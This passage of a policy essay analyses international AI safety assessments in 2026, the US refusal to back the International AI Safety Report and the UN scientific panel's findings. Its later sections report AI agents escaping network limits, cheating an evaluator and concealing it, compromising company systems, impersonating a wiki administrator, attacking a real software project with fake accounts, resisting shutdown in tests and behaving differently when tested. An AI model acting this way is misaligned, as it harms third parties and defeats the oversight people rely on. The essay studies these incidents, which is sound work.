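The decision may also have been less deliberate than these explanations suggest. After Vance's speech in Paris, an official who kept the country's name on a report about AI safety might have had to defend that choice to the White House. Removing the name carried no penalty and did not require objecting to anything in the text. This would fit a government that sent comments and then declined without giving a reason, but it is a guess, as are the other explanations until US officials say more.

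### How much the refusal mattered

There is a strong case that the American refusal was, scientifically, only symbolic. The report did not depend on American money or permission. Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and Berkeley still helped to write it, the largest American AI companies reviewed it, and American officials had a chance to correct mistakes. Backing the report had never committed the United States to any of its findings, so the refusal freed the country from very few obligations.

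Lead writers could still brief people in Washington. At the seminar Xu covered, held a week after publication, Stephen Clare called the report a shared evidence base and said policymakers should try to understand the situation better, whatever their views on policy.

Beijing knows that Washington has seen the report's findings, because Bengio has said publicly that American officials commented on drafts. But the American refusal gives Beijing less reason to expect an American negotiator to start from those findings.

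If a Chinese official had opened talks on AI testing in 2025 by citing the report's section on loss of control, his American counterpart could have treated the report as a document that both governments had helped to produce. In 2026, the American would be accepting a text that China still backed but his own government had refused to endorse. He would probably find it safer to start from American test results, which the Chinese side would have its own reasons to doubt.

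The refusal had a practical cost too. Without a nominee, nobody in the federal government has the job of promoting the findings there.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that, at a meeting about the report in the British High Commission in Ottawa, people from government-linked policy organisations privately worried that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. They wanted a group of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to work on guardrails instead. Such a group could use the Safety Report without asking Washington, and might well use it effectively. But it would not help China and the United States, where most of the leading AI systems come from, reason from the same facts.

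The damage from the refusal is easy to exaggerate. The first edition had nominees from both governments, but there is no public evidence that either used it in talks with the other.

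## AI incidents, the United Nations panel and government positions since March 2026

On 12 February 2026, nine days after Bengio confirmed that the United States would not back the Safety Report, the UN General Assembly held a recorded vote on the members of another scientific body that assesses AI. This was the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

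China was very probably among the 117. It was not one of the four exceptions, and its representative spoke after the vote about what the panel should work on. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, also regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The United States had been less opposed to the panel six months earlier, in August 2025, when the Assembly created it by consensus along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy. The UN reported that American diplomats demanded a vote the same morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

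By February, American officials described the panel and the Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The American representative said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection is misdirected, much as Kratsios's complaints in Delhi were. But it is the fullest reason any American official gave that winter for opposing a scientific review of AI, and it concerns sovereignty and competition. The representative did not dispute any scientific finding, and the panel had not yet produced one.

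Other governments supported the panel but worried about its members. Ukraine abstained because it considered the Russian expert's links to state institutions a possible conflict of interest. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China's representative wanted them to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue".

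Two of the panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the American vote did not remove the American scientists. The members' term runs until 11 February 2029. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

### Two assessments with one chair

Bengio therefore leads both of the international scientific assessments that matter here, which differ a good deal in how they work.

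| | Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | British commission, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Who chooses the scientists | Bengio | The secretary-general recommends, the Assembly appoints |
| Subject in 2026 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Governments' part in the text | Nominees comment on drafts | None |
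| Who settles disagreements | Bengio | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| United States, February 2026 | Not on the list of backers | Voted against the members |
| China, February 2026 | On the list of backers | Supported the panel |

The General Assembly created a panel that works more like the Safety Report than like the IPCC, the model Pouget and colleagues had expected a UN assessment to follow. Governments choose the scientists but do not change the text. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's findings need no UN approval. The Assembly's president said at a UN meeting in June that the co-chairs also brief the Assembly, where members can question them up to twice a year.

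The UN panel has a much wider base than the Safety Report, but it gets no more commitment from states. Chinese and American officials can disown any sentence in the panel's text or the Safety Report, because neither government has agreed to the wording of either.

According to Newsday, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all member states engage on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity. That is a good reason to have the panel, but it concerns the gap between countries that build AI and countries that don't, not the rivalry between China and the United States, which both build it.

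Both assessments leave out military AI, and the General Assembly's resolution requires the UN's to do so. The only joint statement by American and Chinese leaders on human control is therefore outside the scope of both, because it concerns nuclear weapons.

### What the panel found in July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

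The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and there was growing evidence of agents that did not. In laboratory tests, systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as people give them more agency. Existing oversight does not adequately cover systems that pretend to share their trainers' aims, scheme to pursue their own goals or recognise when they are being tested. Such systems could manipulate their own safety tests.

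The panel's evidence on capabilities was newer than that in the February edition of the Safety Report, but much of it supported similar conclusions. The length of software tasks that leading agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months, while the Safety Report had given a figure of roughly seven months. On one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on work lasting up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Because models had improved since researchers collected these results, the panel treated them as a lower bound on current capabilities.

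AI developers reportedly used AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expected this to speed up progress and make people more likely to lose control of systems that might eventually outsmart them.

The panel's most original point was that a human reviewer at the end of an agent's work, or at every step of it, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel thought that people should concentrate on tasks with high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that no machine can yet check. It also found that nobody had made human oversight measurable, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene and whether they can undo an agent's actions. A ministry could therefore employ a reviewer for every decision and still not exercise control, which is close to passive loss of control, a subject the Safety Report has barely covered.

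The panel also relied on the Safety Report, citing its second edition for the evidence dilemma, the gap between what companies and governments know about the companies' models, and its account of misalignment. These citations brought part of the Safety Report's argument to all 193 UN members, including the United States, which had refused to back the report.

If the same warning appears in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's text, governments should not count it twice, because Bengio led the work on both and the later text cites the earlier one. The panel's other 39 members did have to reach a broad consensus on their text, so their agreement adds some support, but less than a second, fully independent review would.

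### Doubts about the panel's independence

On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. In another article in October, Tucker, Dignum and one of those colleagues listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints. The panel does not appear to have replied to either article.

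The panel has given some general assurances about its independence. In the July report, the members state that they had full discretion over the content and do not represent any government or other organisation. According to the September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

These statements mostly concern pressure from governments and UN officials. They barely address pressure from industry, a foreseeable problem for any panel that needs people who understand the newest systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested keeping companies in a separate advisory council and allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. Outsiders can check limits like these much more easily than a general assurance of independence. Publishing the procedures that Britain asked for in February would be the obvious way to answer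 the critics.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN member states. Bengio and Ressa presented the panel's findings but made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits China's request in February and the Delhi declaration. For many governments, getting more AI sooner is more urgent than the risk of losing control of it.

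The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser rather than a minister allowed the administration to hear the discussion without lending it much authority. The EU's representative, by contrast, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

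Participants in the Brookings dialogue later that month thought that international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN panel's report. They listed jobs, biological threats, personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks as shared concerns, but not loss of control, which both reports discuss at length.

### Washington's order and Beijing's organisation

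President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a month before Geneva. The order creates a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to these models for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licences. It also sets up a clearinghouse at the Treasury to help companies find and fix software vulnerabilities.

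The order gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency. CAISI, the centre that tests advanced models, belongs to an agency with only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing or specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered.

If officials used that time to look for signs that a model might evade control, they could learn things that no public report contains. But the process is classified, so the Chinese government would not know what they had found. The order could therefore improve the American government's understanding of loss of control but move the two governments further from a shared baseline.

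On 5 June, Trump also replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum calls for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to be updated within 90 days. Such decisions probably matter more for passive loss of control in the armed forces than anything in the two scientific assessments.

Later in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, because the US government had held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. American policy was evidently less hands-off in practice than the wording of the June order suggests.

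In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI and close an "intelligence gap".

The Safety Report's second edition also has the backing of 29 countries, but they are a very different group. According to the Brookings participants, no Western country and few African ones joined the Chinese organisation. The participants thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and some feared that it and Pax Silica would together harden a division of the world into two camps.

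One smaller Chinese proposal was closer to the Safety Report's concerns. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Joint evaluations that included Chinese systems and tested for loss of control could fill a gap in the February edition's evidence on that risk.

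Neither government is known to have cited the Safety Report to support any of these measures. Both were competing to offer other countries access to AI, and a report on AI's dangers was of little use for that purpose.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When the UN panel published its findings in July 2026, a clear example of what it warned about was already under way. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity skills got past the restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

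The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives this account in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, using disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. It found that no human directed the individual steps. At the Brookings dialogue, a participant described the damage as a breach of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident in late August.

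In a related case that came to light around the same time, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some of them posed as its administrator. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts this as a separate incident and writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months before disclosing it. Such delays are a problem for any assessment based on public evidence, because even a careful review of the published record would miss an undisclosed case.

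### The British test

The other major incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the Safety Report's secretariat. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, on cybersecurity tasks. It had given the model internet access and run it without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

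In October, the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in which its researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said that such an attack would be harmful when the researchers asked it separately. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

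The replays make this the more informative incident about how a model tends to behave. The most comforting explanation, that the model thought everything was a simulation, is now less likely but still possible. If that were the full explanation, telling the model that the target was real should have changed its behavior, but it may not have believed the researchers.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to being tested, a problem Bengio and colleagues had warned about in February.

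### Which of the three conditions were present

Each incident provides some evidence on all three of the second edition's conditions for loss of control: capabilities, propensity and opportunity.

| Condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Enough to compromise parts of two companies' systems, but people still stopped the agents | Enough to attack a real project and invent people, without causing harm |
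| Propensity | Cheating and concealment that nobody directed | Attacks that continued when researchers said the target was real |
| Opportunity | Network restrictions that the agents could get past | Internet access that the testers had switched on |

The first entry is the weakest in both columns. The February edition requires *sufficient* capabilities, and people regained control in both cases. The Hugging Face incident lasted for weeks but involved many separate runs, so it does not show that a single agent pursued one plan throughout. Neither account describes a system that survived determined efforts to shut it down.

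The evidence on propensity has improved more. In February, sceptics could say that models misbehaved in artificial experiments, sometimes after researchers had told them to succeed at all costs. Both new incidents also began as tests, but the agents went on to attack other people's systems outside the test, and OpenAI's agents hid what they had done. Because the tests were of hacking, a readiness to attack computers is not surprising in itself, but the attacks outside the test and the concealment are hard to describe as obedience.

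On opportunity, the two incidents are discouraging because they involved a leading AI developer and a government institute that specialises in AI safety. If these organisations could not keep agents inside a test, an ordinary company with less expertise will probably not do better.

The February edition's conclusion that current systems could not cause a loss of control still holds under that edition's definition, because regaining control in these incidents was neither impossible nor, as far as is known, extremely costly. Under the UN panel's broader definition, people have lost control if they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI was not reliably constraining its agents for part of the summer, so the Hugging Face incident looks like a small and temporary loss of control by that definition.

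Bengio chairs both assessments, so an official could quote one to argue that it happened in 2026 and the other to argue that it did not. This sets back negotiators who need shared definitions.

### The panel's September brief

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the UN panel published its first brief, which covered the Hugging Face incident and loss of control. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance among the likely subjects of its briefs. Bengio said in the press release that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

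The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver lesson was that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and then hide it. Better security would deal with the first problem but may not stop agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor estimated its probability, but it warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It made no recommendations, but reviewed methods such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use.

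It argues that failures can cross borders and that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. China and the United States would each learn something from the other's accidents, even if they disagreed about the chance of catastrophe. But an accident report can also reveal what a country's models can do, which neither government will want to disclose.

Xinhua covered the brief the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). It reported both lessons fairly and included the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it omitted the three conditions. It also accurately identified OpenAI and Hugging Face as American companies, which could easily lead a Chinese reader to conclude that American developers are careless. The article gives no indication of what the Chinese government made of the findings.

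### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had misread the incident. In their view, the agents did not malfunction, because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They thought the panel should have asked who built the system and what incentives the company had to secure it.

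Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's language. The panel explains in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere in the brief, it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. Tucker and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a model's written reasoning only reflects what text is plausible given its training and input.

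They are right that the panel's wording goes further than its disclaimer allows. But their account of the cause is closer to the panel's than they suggest. This kind of harmful shortcut is a standard example of goal misspecification, which the Safety Report lists as a cause of misalignment. The incident can involve both misalignment and corporate negligence, and the panel did say that people had neglected basic security.

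The remaining disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues want governments to hold companies liable, which governments could do without taking a position on catastrophic risk. The panel also discussed liability but saw difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm to pay.

Liability is much less useful between rival states than within one country, where it has many advantages. A Chinese company harmed by an American AI agent would have to win its case in one country and enforce the judgment in the other, and each government would be tempted to protect its own industry. Liability also works best after harm has occurred, so it offers little protection against an irreversible loss of control.

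### Bengio at the Security Council

Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States all have permanent seats. He said the agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt by the companies, but said that many independent experts had validated the evidence.

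He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it. He also said governments should license the most advanced AI and require developers to carry liability insurance. He called on countries to agree on a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

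Bengio said that the race between companies was a choice and that everyone would lose it. He said that a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago want the same things for their children.

The speech was much more prescriptive than either assessment he chairs. The Safety Report recommends no policies, and he and Ressa had avoided recommendations in Geneva so as not to politicise the evidence. He also told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", two days after his panel declined to estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control was.

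Bengio's speech made the Safety Report easier to dismiss, though its findings were no less true. As chair, he has the last word on the report's text. An American official who already suspected that international AI science was a route to regulation could now point out that the chair had asked the Security Council for licences. Bengio was entitled to his views, and may well have thought that silence would be irresponsible after the events of the summer.

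### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Kahn reported on 1 September that Beijing had set out its demands on AI ahead of a summit with the United States. Such demands need not concern safety. In Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese side had used talks on AI to object to American restrictions. Neither government is known to have raised the Safety Report with the other in 2026.

In July, the Brookings participants expected the UN meetings in September to produce little of substance unless China and the United States cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models or how to report AI risks to the financial system. The two governments could work on either problem without first agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.

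The participants also disagreed about Beijing's view of catastrophic risk. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take it seriously only if they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds. Full details of most of the summer's incidents became public only after that discussion.

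### Who will publish the next edition

The Safety Report still depended on Britain when its second edition came out. The UK AI Security Institute hosted its secretariat, as IISD noted in its summary. No long-term host for the report has emerged.

At a session in Delhi on 20 February, Bengio pledged to keep supporting this kind of reporting, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Britain does not appear to have announced a third edition or said who would pay for one. A third edition on the same schedule as the first two would come out in early 2027, a few months before the UN panel's next annual report, which is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May.

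The case for a third edition is weaker than it was, because the UN panel has shown that it can work quickly. A government could reasonably ask why it needs both the report and the panel. Bengio's team published Key Updates in 2025 when the evidence changed, but it was the UN panel that assessed the Hugging Face incident in 2026, within about two months.

The best reason to keep the Safety Report alongside the UN panel is that it can go deeper. The panel has to cover education, farming, culture and children's rights as well as loss of control. Its July findings on loss of control took up a few paragraphs, compared with about eight pages in the second edition of the Safety Report. But keeping both would not solve the political problem, because China supports both assessments and the United States has turned away from both.

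A third edition would have to consider whether the February conclusion about current systems still holds. One incident it would have to consider occurred during a test conducted by the institute that provides the report's secretariat. The new edition could probably assess that incident fairly, since the institute has published its own investigation, but it would be wise to have an independent reviewer check that part of the text.
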